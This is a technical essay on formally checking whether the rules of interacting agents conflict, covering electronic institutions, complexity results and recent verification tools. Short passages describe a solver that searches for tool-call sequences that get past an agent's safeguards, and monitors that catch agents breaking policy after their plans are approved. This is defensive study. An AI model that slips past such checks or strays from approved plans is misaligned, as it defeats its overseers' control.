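Sometimes there is no neutral choice. Suppose again that H and S share a portal that holds the only copy of their messages. S asks to delete a pharmacist's name under S2, but the hospital's policy forbids it because of H3. Under the intersection rule, the portal refuses the request, so S breaks S2. If the portal allowed the deletion, H would break H3. Under Somoza's draft, the shorter storage period always prevails, so S2 would prevail over H3. Both methods apply what looks like the stricter setting, but the intersection rule restricts deletion, while Somoza's draft restricts storage.

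Before the agents start, a static check could find both problems by testing whether the rules allow some way to fulfil each obligation. Neither agent could solve the problems itself, so the checker would have to refer them to the agents' owners, as Janz and colleagues suggest for demands that can't both be met. The hospital might move the noon deadline or let H buy from another supplier, or the supplier might exempt hospitals from S1. Separate copies of the shared portal would be enough to resolve the conflict over it.

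## Electronic institutions as a shared rulebook

Comparing agents in pairs takes a lot of work when many organisations trade. A group of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so a marketplace of 100 agents would need 4,950 comparisons, and adding one more agent would require another 100. Each comparison would also require two owners to disclose their rules.

The alternative is to write one set of rules for the place where the agents meet, and to check each agent against it on entry. A hundred agents then need 100 checks, plus one of the rulebook itself, and each newcomer needs one more. In an auction house, for example, bidders know what to expect from the house rules, so they don't study each other's purchasing policies.

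In computer science, an electronic institution is a formally specified environment that fixes the roles, messages and rules for every agent that enters. The idea goes back to Pablo Noriega's 1997 thesis on automated auctions, which took a fish market as its model.

### The parts of an institution

Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (2004), define an institution from the bottom up. It starts with a shared vocabulary, which lists the things agents can talk about, and a set of message types, such as requests and promises. Every message has the form

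ι(ag, r, ag′, r′, p, t)

Here agent ag, in role r, sends content p to agent ag′, in role r′, at time t, and ι is the type of message. The institution's clock supplies the time, so the agents can't disagree about which message came first.

Roles, such as buyer and supplier, come next. They let a designer write rules before knowing which agents will turn up.

A scene is a conversation between roles, drawn as a graph. Each point is a state of the conversation, and each arrow is a message that may come next. A scene has one initial state and at least one final state. It also sets how many agents may play each role, such as exactly one auctioneer and at least two bidders.

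Finally, a performative structure links the scenes, which can run in sequence, in parallel or repeatedly. In the expression s₁.(s₂|s₃)⁵.s₄, agents go through scene s₁, then s₂ and s₃ in parallel five times, and then s₄.

A complete run through the institution, from the start to a final state, is a dialogue, a trace in which every action is a message. A delivery of medicine therefore counts within the institution only once somebody reports it.

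### Norm consistency

Esteva and colleagues use two kinds of rule. An integrity norm forbids agents from sending certain messages, either alone or in combination. An obligation requires agents to send certain messages after certain others have been sent. Both can include conditions, such as a price above 100.

An institution is norm consistent if at least one of its dialogues

- breaks no integrity norm, and
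- leaves no obligation pending.

The checker tries the dialogues one at a time, filling in possible values for drugs, prices and so on. Any dialogue it finds that meets both requirements is a witness. The search always finishes if every set in the vocabulary is finite.

This definition closely resembles weak compatibility, which also requires a single successful trace. Here, a trace succeeds by reaching a final state instead of completing the task.

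### A small medicine market

The purchase by the hospital's agent, H, from the supplier's agent, S, needs only one scene:

| State | Message that may come next | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buyer requests a binding quote for a drug | 1 |
| 1 | Supplier gives the quote | 3 |
| 1 | Buyer names the patient | 2 |
| 2 | Supplier gives the quote | 3 |
| 3 | Buyer orders the drug | 4 |
| 4 | Supplier confirms delivery | 5 (final) |

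Suppose the market adopts H1, H2 and S1 as rules for all its members. H2 (get a quote before ordering) needs no norm, because the graph contains no path to an order that avoids a quote. The other two become integrity norms, in which ⊥ stands for a violation:

- H1: the buyer names the patient → ⊥
- S1: the supplier gives a quote in state 1 ∧ the drug is controlled → ⊥

The market also imposes an obligation on suppliers to confirm delivery after an order. If the vocabulary contains only paracetamol and morphine, the checker has four cases to consider, leaving aside differences in names, prices and times:

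| Path | Paracetamol | Morphine |
|---|---|---|
| Request, quote, order, delivery | Complies | Breaks S1 |
| Request, patient named, quote, order, delivery | Breaks H1 | Breaks H1 |

The market is norm consistent because one case, paracetamol, complies, but that doesn't help a hospital that needs morphine. If the designer removes paracetamol from the vocabulary and reruns the check, the market fails. A designer should therefore run the check separately for each kind of business the market is meant to support.

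### Dead ends in a market that passes

The full market has a more serious defect. No norm forbids H to request a quote for morphine, and if H does so in state 1, the agents reach the same deadlock as before, although neither has broken a rule. If the market also obliged suppliers to answer every request with a quote, S would have to break one norm or the other.

A companion paper, *Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2004), calls the search for at least one compliant dialogue "one option", which leaves room for a stricter test. The natural candidate requires every partial dialogue that has broken no integrity norm to have some continuation that reaches a final state, breaks no integrity norm and fulfils every obligation. The medicine market fails this test because the partial dialogue "H requests a quote for morphine" has no such continuation.

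Inspecting the graph alone would not reveal the problem, because state 1 has two paths to a final state. It becomes a dead end only when the drug is morphine and the norms forbid both paths. Esteva and colleagues warn that a scene may contain states with no path to a final state, and they point to separate methods for finding them. The designer has to remove the forbidden arrows before looking for such states.

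An easy repair is to add an arrow from state 1 on which the supplier declines to quote and the conversation ends. The market then passes the stricter test, because the agents can always leave. However, it now also passes the original check when morphine is the only drug in the vocabulary, because a request followed by a refusal is a compliant dialogue even though nobody can buy anything. The checker should accept any final state when it tests whether agents can leave, but only dialogues with a confirmed delivery when it tests whether they can trade.

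The market could also warn its members about paths that lead to a particular obligation. Esteva and colleagues suggest extracting the part of an institution in which agents never incur that obligation, so that an agent can avoid those paths. For H, this part would leave out requests for morphine.

### Checking an agent on entry

An agent that enters an institution brings its own rules, so it has to know whether it can obey both sets together. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues study agents that receive new norms as explicit rules and try to adapt their behaviour to them in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (2015). The paper expresses the norms in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens.

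Van Riemsdijk and colleagues distinguish two standards of compliance. Under weak compliance, an agent may abort its activity to avoid breaking a norm. Strong compliance applies to traces that never end, so the agent can't avoid a violation by aborting. They show that not every agent can comply strongly with every set of norms, and then look for conditions that guarantee it. An institution therefore can't just give newcomers its rules and rely on them to adapt. Even an agent that could adapt may decide not to, a possibility their earlier paper *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (2013) allows for.

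H can comply weakly with almost any market by leaving when it gets stuck, so a hospital will want to know more than whether H complies weakly before it relies on the market for morphine.

A market cannot replace comparison in pairs by checking only that each entrant has at least one dialogue in which it completes its business without breaking the market's rules or its own. Suppose the market drops H1 and S1 from its norms, so that they bind only H and S respectively. H passes the test for morphine because the market allows a supplier to quote without knowing the patient. S passes because the market allows a buyer to name the patient. Both agents enter, but they get stuck when H asks for a quote.

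To pass a sound entry test, an entrant must have a strategy that obeys both the market's norms and the entrant's own rules, and that completes the task with any partner that obeys the market's norms. If H and S both pass, they can trade with each other, because S's strategy obeys the market's norms and so is one that H's strategy can handle, and vice versa. The same argument covers any two members in matching roles, so n checks are enough. As with robust compatibility, the market's norms must include duties to reply and deliver. Otherwise a partner could stay silent without breaking the norms, and every entrant would fail the test.

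Under this test, the market can't admit both H and S for morphine:

| The market's norm on controlled drugs | H | S |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers must quote without learning who the patient is | Passes | Fails |
| Buyers must name the patient | Fails | Passes |
| Either practice is allowed | Fails | Fails |

The market cannot reconcile H1 with S1, but before any agent sends a message, its operator can decide which of them has to change.

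The test also excludes agents that could have traded. If the market lets suppliers choose whether to insist on the patient's identity, H fails because some supplier might, even if 95 of 100 never would. Checking H against each supplier separately would have let it trade with those 95. An operator can recover some of this trade by creating separate roles for suppliers that ask for the patient's identity and suppliers that don't, and checking H only against the second role.

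### Blocking messages and punishing violations

The argument for n checks assumes that members obey the market's norms. AMELI, the software that runs many of these institutions, enforces those norms by placing a program called a governor between each agent and the institution. The governor forwards a message only if it matches an arrow leaving the current state. Researchers call this approach regimentation.

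In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues object that it severely limits the agents' autonomy. They add a way to let violations happen and respond to them. When the institution detects a violation, an enforcement agent has a duty to punish the offender. The institution can also detect when an enforcer neglects this duty. In their example, an agent that smokes during a scene loses 50 credits.

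For H1, blocking is clearly better than fining, because a fine can't make a patient's name private again once S has read it. But a governor can only block messages. It can't make S confirm a delivery, so obligations need penalties or some other incentive.

Blocking also makes dead ends harder to escape. With fines, S could give the morphine quote, pay 50 credits and let the purchase go ahead if its owner thought the sale was worth it. If a governor blocks the quote, the agents stay in state 1. A designer who relies on blocking therefore has more reason to apply the stricter test for dead ends.

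Some violations leave no trace inside the institution. *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, describes mWater, a simulated market for water rights based on Spanish regulations. One rule requires the parties to register every transfer within 15 days. Another rule leaves the parties to start the registration themselves, and the software can't force an agent to enter a scene.

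In their scenario, user A sells a water right to user B, and neither registers the sale. A then sells the same right to user C for an overlapping period. C registers the purchase and obtains approval. No one discovers the violation until C tries to draw the water and finds none, because B is already using it. C files a grievance, a jury examines both agreements, and A and B receive penalties.

A norm-consistency check would not have prevented this. Rules pass the check if they allow at least one good dialogue, and mWater's rules allow one in which everyone registers.

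The supplier's duty to delete personal data after 30 days (S2) has the same weakness. S deletes the data on its own servers, which the medicine market can't monitor. The market could require S to report each deletion, but the report might be false.

Aldewereld and colleagues suggest replacing a rule that is hard to enforce with one that is easier to enforce. For example, the winner of an auction must pay, but it might disconnect before paying. If every agent has to leave a deposit on entry, the auction house can pay the seller from the winner's deposit. This works well for debts but would work less well for S2, since the market could keep S's deposit only if it found out about the undeleted data.

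### Turning abstract rules into messages

A governor can act only on messages, whereas laws and company policies mostly describe conduct in general terms. In an example from Aldewereld and colleagues, agents have a duty to identify themselves on entering an auction, but the institution has no message called "identify". The designer has to add a link, which the researchers call a "counts-as" relation, so that giving a certificate to the manager, who then checks it, counts as identifying oneself.

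These links resemble domain axioms, and each institution writes its own. One medicine market might count only a patient's name as patient data, while another might include the ward and the time of the operation, which together could reveal who the patient is. The same message from H could then comply with the first market's version of H1 and break the second's. Before H enters either market, the hospital needs to compare what that market counts as patient data with what its own privacy policy means, which is difficult when the policy's terms are vague.

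The source material can also be inconsistent. Criado and colleagues report that laws governing a single subject are often contradictory or ambiguous, and that a local procedure may fail to ensure what a general law requires. In mWater, registration is mandatory, but the procedure for it starts voluntarily, which undermines the requirement. A designer who encodes both rules faithfully will reproduce this loophole.

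### What agent protocols offer in 2026

Few of these parts exist in the protocols that today's agents use. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (June 2026) examined five of these protocols for six features that a self-governing community of agents would need: membership, structured deliberation, voting, a record of dissent, referral to humans, and an audit trail. They rated each feature as supported, partial or absent in each protocol's specification.

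None of the five fully supports any of the six features. Voting, dissent and referral to humans are absent from all of them. Membership, the feature an entry check depends on most, is at best partial:

| Protocol | Main purpose | Membership | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Access to tools | Absent | Clients and servers, with no group to join |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Delegating tasks | Partial | Agent Cards, which directories can list |
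| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | Structured messages | Partial | Roles within a conversation |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Routing messages | Absent | Decentralised identities |
| ERC-8004 | Trust between agents | Partial | Identity and reputation registries on the Ethereum blockchain |

An agent joins A2A just by publishing a card. No protocol has a step for admitting an agent to a community or removing it, so there is no natural point for an entry check.

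The ratings cover only what is in the specifications, which developers can extend. A2A's extension mechanism lets them add new kinds of data and new state machines, which could in principle represent scenes and norms. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet proposed an extension for governance.

Their list also omits much of what an electronic institution needs. They treat the enforcement of norms as part of deliberation and voting, and don't ask whether a protocol can express a prohibition or a conversation graph. A protocol could score fully on all six features and still give a checker no rules to compare an entering agent with. ACP comes closest to supplying scenes, since it has separate message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and counter-offering.

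### Testing language models against a common definition

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests a much looser kind of shared rulebook, a few sentences of plain English, with agents that must cooperate without any earlier contact. The agents receive a "coordination-friendly definition", which developers could agree on without knowing which agents would meet or what they would do.

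In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but the players have no agreement on whether it means "cat" or "dog". She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5. Either player can instead quit for a point or less. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took "dog" to be the natural reading.

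The handwritten definition rules out any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention. A plan fails if its signalling code could be swapped for an equivalent one, or if two players in identical positions could swap their roles. Hayler and colleagues added this text to the agents' prompts and compared the results over 50 or 100 games for each entry below. In these tests, the same model played both sides:

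| Game | Model | Mean score without / with definition | Failure rate without / with definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 / 5.00 | 53% / 0% |
| Cat and dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 / 5.00 | 9% / 0% |
| Ad hoc conventions | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 / 50.00 | 4% / 0% |
| Ad hoc conventions | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 / 50.00 | 16% / 0% |
| Brittle bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 / −15.86 | 14% / 30% |
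| Brittle bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.00 / −13.72 | 10% / 10% |

The definition also worked between different models in the cat and dog game. Hayler and colleagues paired four models in all 16 combinations and ran five games for each. Every combination averaged exactly 5 points with the definition, whereas the averages ranged from −1 to 7 without it. Showing the agents examples of good coordination from other games was less reliable than giving them the definition.

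The other two games show that such a rule can have drawbacks. "Ad hoc conventions" repeats a similar guessing problem for ten rounds, so the players have time to work out a code. With the definition, they took the safe option nearly every time and gave up many of the points they could have earned. In "brittle bridge", two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the definition, Grok's average improved, but its failure rate rose because the agents sometimes waited for each other to step on first. They needed a leader to cross, and the definition discouraged them from choosing one arbitrarily.

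Hayler and colleagues also built something closer to an entry check, in which the agents were programs that language models had written in advance. Another model, acting as a critic, judged each player's program against the definition without considering the other player's program, and approved a pair only if both complied. If a program failed, the critic rewrote it, for up to four rounds.

They used this critic in an automated search for a better definition, scoring each candidate by how well independently written programs played together. The winning definition has agents prefer actions that would still make sense under several interpretations a partner might plausibly have. This loosely resembles the sound entry test, which requires a strategy that works with every permitted partner. However, the gains were modest for programs written by different models, and the critic relied on a language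 model's judgement, whereas the entry test requires a proof.

Unlike H and S, the players in these games all shared a single score, and none had an owner whose rules it had to obey. Neither H1 nor S1 is an arbitrary convention, so both agents could satisfy the definition and still be unable to trade morphine. To make that trade possible, the market would need a norm specifying who must disclose the patient's identity.

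## When a definite answer can be computed, and at what cost

Every check described so far needs a program that compares rules and stops with an answer. The language the owners write their rules in determines whether such a program can exist and how long it takes. In general, the more a language can express, the harder its rules are to compare.

A question is decidable if some algorithm always ends with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm always ends with the right answer when that answer is yes, but may run forever when it is no. If a semi-decidable check has run for an hour without a result, the user can't tell whether the answer is no or the program needs more time.

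### Rules about a fixed list of facts

The simplest rules connect yes-or-no facts from a fixed list with "and", "or" and "not", as in "if the drug is controlled and the order is urgent, a pharmacist has signed". To check whether H and S can trade under such rules, a checker looks for a combination of yes-or-no answers that satisfies every rule of both agents and includes a delivery. Thirty facts have about a billion possible combinations.

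Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that this problem is NP-complete. Checking whether a given combination satisfies the rules is quick, but nobody knows whether any method can always find a satisfying combination quickly. Such a method would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. In practice, solvers can often handle thousands of facts because they rule out large groups of combinations at once.

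Finding a conflict is harder than finding a way to comply, because the checker must find a situation in which every available action breaks a rule. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe the situation and ten describe what H does, the checker may have to rule out all 1,024 of H's options in each of about a million situations. Having to check every option in each situation puts the problem one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of problems by difficulty.

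### Rules about the order of actions

H2 (get a binding quote before ordering) concerns the order of events, which a fixed list of facts captures poorly. A finite automaton handles it well. This is a diagram with a fixed number of states, in which each action either moves the automaton to another state, leaves it where it is or breaks a rule. The morphine purchase needs four small automata:

| Automaton | States | Action it blocks |
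|---|---|---|
| H1 | One state only | H names the patient |
| H2 | No quote yet; quote received | H orders before a quote |
| S1 | Patient unknown; patient known | S quotes while the patient is unknown |
| Task | Nothing ordered; ordered; delivered | S delivers before an order |

The checker combines the four automata into one, with a state for each combination of their states, 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 in total. An action is possible only if none of the four blocks it. The agents start with no quote, the patient unknown and nothing ordered. From there, the rules block naming the patient, quoting, ordering and delivering. H can only ask for a quote, which changes none of the four states. The checker has therefore explored every state the agents can reach, and it can report that no trace of any length completes the purchase.

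This product construction goes back to Michael Rabin and Dana Scott in 1959. If the automaton for H's rules has 20 states and the one for S's has 30, the combined automaton has at most 600, which a computer can search almost instantly. But the number of combinations multiplies with every added agent, so ten agents with 20 states each have about 10 trillion.

Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of automata is unlimited. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and every known method can take exponential time. Even two agents can face this difficulty if each rule has its own automaton, because 20 automata with two states each have more than a million combinations of states.

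### Rules in temporal logic

Drawing automata by hand is tedious, so designers often write rules in linear temporal logic. "Whenever H asks, S later answers" becomes □(ask → ◇answer), where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". H and S are weakly compatible if at least one finite trace satisfies all their rules and ◇(task complete).

In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi show that this question is also PSPACE-complete. To prove that it is at least that hard, they translate planning problems into temporal logic. The formula describes the starting situation, what each action requires and changes, and the goal, so some trace satisfies it exactly when a plan exists. This kind of planning was already known to be PSPACE-complete. Checking weak compatibility is therefore as hard as this kind of planning, and a witness trace is a joint plan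 for H and S.

Temporal logic can't express everything that automata can. For example, no temporal logic formula can require a trace to have an even number of steps. Checking formulas can still take a lot of computation because a short formula can stand for a very large automaton. In *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, Smith and Vardi (2021) report the same PSPACE-complete result for an extension of the logic that is as expressive as automata, so designers can have the extra expressiveness without moving to a harder class of problem.

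Anyone who copies rules from software that runs indefinitely should check what those rules mean on finite traces. On an infinite trace, □◇answer requires S to keep answering forever. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, a formula of this form concerns only the last step. S could ignore every request but one and still comply if the trace ended with an answer.

### Finding a strategy that always works

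Robust compatibility requires each agent to have a strategy that succeeds whatever the other does within its rules. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, treat a similar problem as a game. If the combined automaton is already available, the solution is simple:

1. Mark every state in which the task is complete.
2. Mark every state from which H has an action that leads to a marked state however S responds.
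3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

H has a winning strategy if the starting state ends up marked. The time grows in proportion to the number of states, so 600 states can be handled quickly.

The problem takes a lot of computation because the checker has to build an automaton from temporal formulas. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula it comes from. It may also be nondeterministic, meaning that it can have several possible next states, and which one is right depends on how the trace continues. This is fine when searching for one good trace, but H can't know what S will do next, so the checker has to convert the automaton into a deterministic one. The conversion can increase its size exponentially again. If the first translation gives 1,024 states, the conversion could give 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

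De Giacomo and Vardi prove that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no method can avoid doubly exponential running time in the worst case. Checking robust rather than weak compatibility therefore adds much more computation when the rules are written in temporal logic than when they are already small automata.

In De Giacomo and Vardi's game, the opponent can do anything, but S has rules. A checker can account for those rules by also marking the states in which S has been the first to break one. This works if S must answer within a day, because S would break that rule at a definite moment, but not if S must only answer "eventually", because there is no moment at which S has broken that rule.

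Zhu's overview explains that constraints on the other side generally have to cover infinite traces, since an agent may need an unlimited number of the other side's actions to finish its task. The worst-case complexity class is the same as for finite traces, but the algorithms are much harder to use in practice. Owners can make the check easier by setting a deadline for every duty to reply or deliver.

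### Nested subcontracts and a puzzle with no general solution

A finite automaton can't keep track of an unlimited number of unfinished jobs. Suppose a supplier may subcontract part of an order, its subcontractor may do the same, and each firm must close its own subcontracts before it closes the order it received. A program can check this rule with a stack, a list in which it adds and removes items only at the top. A set of traces is context-free if a program with a fixed number of states and one stack can recognise it.

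Weak compatibility is still decidable if only one agent's rules need a stack, but not if both agents' rules do. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Micha Perles and Eli Shamir proved in 1961 that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free languages, whether they have a string (here, a trace) in common.

The argument relies on a puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946. Suppose S makes deliveries of two kinds, *a* and *b*, and afterwards issues numbered receipts, starting with the latest batch. The two owners have different rules about what each receipt must cover:

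| Receipt | Must cover, under H's rules | Must cover, under S's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *a*, then *b* |
| 2 | *b*, then *a* | *a* |

The trace "*a*, *b*, *a*, receipt 2, receipt 1" satisfies both owners' rules. Under H's rules, receipt 2 covers the last two deliveries and receipt 1 covers the first. Under S's rules, receipt 2 covers only the last delivery and receipt 1 covers the first two. A program can check a trace against either owner's rules with one stack. It adds each delivery to the top, then removes the deliveries that each receipt covers.

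Finding a trace that satisfies both owners means finding a series of receipts for which the two columns spell out the same deliveries. That is easy for this table, but Post proved that no algorithm can determine for every such table whether a solution exists. An algorithm that could always decide whether two context-free rule sets share a trace could also determine this for every table, so no such algorithm exists.

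Limiting the nesting depth avoids the problem. If the owners allow at most three levels of subcontracting, a finite automaton can track them all, and the product construction applies again.

### Rules about everyone and someone

Many rules refer to people or things in general, such as "every order needs a signature from some pharmacist on duty". First-order logic can express such rules directly. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in this logic, whether it is true in all circumstances.

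One rule is enough to cause this difficulty, as Halpern and Weissman, in *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, demonstrate. Take the rule "if *f*, then Alice may open the file", where *f* is any statement that doesn't mention permissions, and let *P* stand for "Alice may open the file". The rule guarantees Alice's permission if the following is always true:

(*f* → *P*) → *P*

This formula is equivalent to "*f* or *P*". Since *f* has no connection with permissions, "*f* or *P*" is always true only if *f* is always true, which no algorithm can determine for every *f*.

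Halpern and Weissman trace the undecidability to two features: conditions that mix "every" and "some", and functions that a rule can apply repeatedly, such as "the supervisor of", which generate an endless chain of terms. Without these features the question becomes decidable, but it can still be harder than an NP-complete problem.

### Which answer a search can confirm

Kurt Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem implies that every contradiction in first-order logic has a finite proof. A program that works through all possible proofs will therefore eventually find a contradiction between two rule sets if there is one. If the rules are consistent, it may run forever.

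A search for a compliant trace checks short traces against the rules first, then longer ones. If a finite trace completes the task without breaking a rule, the search eventually finds it; otherwise, the search may never end.

| The program looks for | It can always confirm | It may never confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that first-order rules contradict each other | That they are contradictory | That they are consistent |
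| A finite trace that obeys the rules and completes the task | That the agents are weakly compatible | That they are not |

Running both kinds of search side by side settles more cases, but not all. Suppose a hospital requires every staff member to have a more senior colleague who approves their purchases. A proof search finds no contradiction, because an imaginary hospital with infinitely many ranks could follow the rule. A search through finite hospitals of increasing size never finds one that complies, because someone is always at the top. Both programs run forever, although a person can easily see that no real hospital could follow the rule.

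Designers of electronic institutions can avoid this by keeping every set of values finite. Esteva and colleagues test whether an institution allows at least one dialogue that complies with its norms, using a restricted kind of first-order reasoning that they describe as semi-decidable. With finite sets, the problem reduces to rules about a fixed list of facts and becomes decidable.

The work then grows exponentially with the number of variables, and faster when each has more possible values. Six variables with ten values each have a million combinations, and 12 have a trillion. Esteva and colleagues suggest using constraint solving to discard unsuitable values early. Coarser units also reduce the work. A clock for H's duty to keep messages for five years needs about 158 million values if it counts seconds, but about 1,800 if it counts days. A designer should use the coarsest unit that still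 distinguishes compliance from violation.

### Rules that run as programs

An owner may also leave a decision to a program. Suppose S's rule is to quote whenever its risk software approves the buyer. To determine whether S could ever quote to H, a checker would have to predict whether the software would ever approve H. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can answer such questions for every program. His theorem covers every property of a program's results, except those that all programs have or none have.

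The theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, so the risk software is a finite automaton and S's behaviour is decidable in principle. But a program with one megabyte of memory can have around 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, which is too many to search exhaustively.

### Does undecidability make the check hopeless?

These theorems show that no algorithm can compare every pair of rule sets written in the more powerful languages. They would make checking H's rules against S's hopeless only if three further assumptions held, none of them very convincing: the owners need one of those languages, the check must cover exchanges of any length, and a check that sometimes fails to answer is useless.

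Halpern and Weissman challenge the assumption that policies need a language that mixes "every" and "some". They collected policies from libraries, ranging from small public ones to the Library of Congress, and studied large parts of US legislation on medical privacy and social security. All of these could be written without mixing the two. For instance, "anyone accompanied by a librarian may enter the stacks" can be expressed without "some librarian" as "for any two people, if one is a librarian and accompanies the other, the other may enter the stacks".

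Halpern and Weissman then defined a restricted language, Lithium, which limits how rules can combine. Two rules sometimes permit something that neither permits alone. If Alice may cry when she is happy and may cry when she is not, she may always cry, but a program has to combine the rules to find this out. With other rules, such as "if someone may play, so may their boss", a program can keep deriving new rules about bosses of bosses without end. Roughly, Lithium allows at most one part of each rule to have its opposite elsewhere in the rules, which keeps the number of combinations small.

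A program can answer questions about permissions in Lithium in time that grows as a low power of the length of the rules. It can also test whether two sets of policies are consistent. In Halpern and Weissman's example, which is close to H's situation, a hospital combines its own rules on access to medical files with state law, and the program checks for any action that the combined set both permits and forbids.

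However, rules that are logically consistent can still conflict in some situations. Suppose faculty members may chair committees and students may not. These two rules are consistent because both can be true if no student is a faculty member. A program that tests only for consistency may therefore accept them, although a student who is also a faculty member would be both permitted and forbidden to chair a committee. Marcus's definition has the same weakness, since rules pass if there is one possible world in which they don't conflict. Halpern and Weissman recommend showing such hidden assumptions to the people who wrote the policies, who may prefer to change the rules.

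Lithium also covers only permissions and prohibitions. It can reveal that one document permits what another forbids, but it cannot express obligations or tasks, so it could not detect that H and S are unable to trade morphine. To detect this, the owners need a language that describes sequences of actions, such as finite automata or temporal logic, which are also decidable.

Worst-case results can also make decidable languages look less practical than they are. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, note that many problems are manageable in practice even though their worst cases are not, and call for research on the "practical complexity" of analysing norms. FL, one of the tools they describe, translates norms into temporal logic and passes them to software-checking programs that engineers had spent decades improving. At the time, however, people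 had tried such tools only on small but fairly realistic cases.

### Searching up to a fixed length

A checker can also limit the length of the traces. If the number of possible actions is finite, the number of traces is then finite too, so the search always ends.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, uses this approach for skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular job. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. The aim is to prove that an agent using the skill never goes beyond them. Metere combines three methods:

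- one program analyses the scripts without running them and calculates the most they could do;
- a type checker rejects any tool call that needs an undeclared capability;
- a solver searches for a sequence of calls that would get past the safeguards.

Metere treats the language model as an adversary that may request anything, and does not try to verify it. The proof depends instead on software that intercepts every request before it takes effect, so it doesn't require predicting what the model will do. The proof therefore covers what the agent can't do, but not whether it will finish its job.

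The solver's search covers up to ten capabilities and eight steps. At each step, the agent can use one of the ten capabilities or attempt something undeclared, which gives 11⁸, or about 210 million, possible sequences. Extending the search to 12 steps would raise the number to more than 3 trillion. Adding a second agent with ten capabilities of its own would raise the eight-step figure to about 38 billion. Solvers don't have to try every sequence separately, but this growth still limits how large a search they can complete.

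Any violation the search finds is real within the model, but if it finds none, a longer sequence might still contain one. Suppose S must have a signed contract with any buyer that places ten orders in a month, and the hospital forbids H from signing contracts. A search that stops after eight steps never reaches the tenth order, so it reports no conflict.

A bounded search can sometimes answer the question as definitely as an unlimited one. In a combined automaton with 600 states, the shortest trace that completes the task never visits the same state twice, because the agents could skip the steps between the two visits. That trace therefore has at most 599 steps, so if a search up to that length finds no compliant trace, none exists.

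An agreed maximum length has the same effect. If the hospital and the supplier agree that every purchase ends within 20 messages, the checker needs to search only exchanges of up to 20 messages and check any deadlines that fall due later.

### Allowing the answer "unknown"

A checker that stops after a set time and reports "unknown" is still useful if it settles most cases and its yes-or-no answers are correct. The agents' owners then have to decide what the agents may do when the result is "unknown".

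He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a system for single agents that works this way. Before the agent uses any tools, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language. An automated verifier, Dafny, then tries to prove that:

- every tool call meets the tool's requirements;
- the plan can't get stuck at an intermediate step;
- every route through the plan obeys the policy.

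One of their examples is a plan for cancelling an airline booking. The plan looks up the reservation and checks that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, but the policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown. The verifier detects the missing step and rejects the plan, and the model tries again. If no plan passes after eight retries, the system uses the one it has proved the most about. A monitor then checks every tool call as the agent proposes it, whether or not the plan passed.

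He and colleagues tested the system with four language models on 207 tasks involving airline bookings, retail orders, and work with files and documents. Agents using the system committed no violations, while no other safeguard tested kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations in any test. Writing the rules for each set of tasks took a few hours and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. He and colleagues counted violations only against those formulas, some of which they had to correct or add while auditing the results.

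In the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, the verifier approved 65 of 68 plans, largely because the model could draw on a library of sub-plans that the verifier had already approved for standard procedures such as refunds. When the model had to write each plan from scratch, only 38 of 60 passed. Dividing rules into small, separately checked procedures might similarly help two owners whose full rule sets are too large to compare at once.

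Agents could still break the rules after their plan was approved, because they were free to depart from it. With verification and sub-plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini completed only 80% of the airline tasks without violations, and Gemini 3 Flash only 58%. Adding the monitor raised both to 100%.

The system had more trouble completing tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks and 90% of the retail tasks, but only 19% of the work with files and documents, and the other models did worse. The extra planning also raised the cost of an airline task for Opus from about 32 to 80 cents.

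The same method could check part of the exchange between H and S if H's plan treated S as a tool that answers a price request with either a binding quote or an estimate. A plan with no branch for an estimate would fail the test for getting stuck. But He and colleagues count a safe halt as an acceptable ending, so the verifier would also have to require a delivery, as in the medicine market.

If the verifier can't determine whether the rules conflict, a hospital could reasonably let H proceed when it is restocking paracetamol and can try another supplier tomorrow. If a ward needs morphine tonight, the hospital would do better to give the order to a pharmacist from the start.

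## What is lost when natural-language rules are formalised

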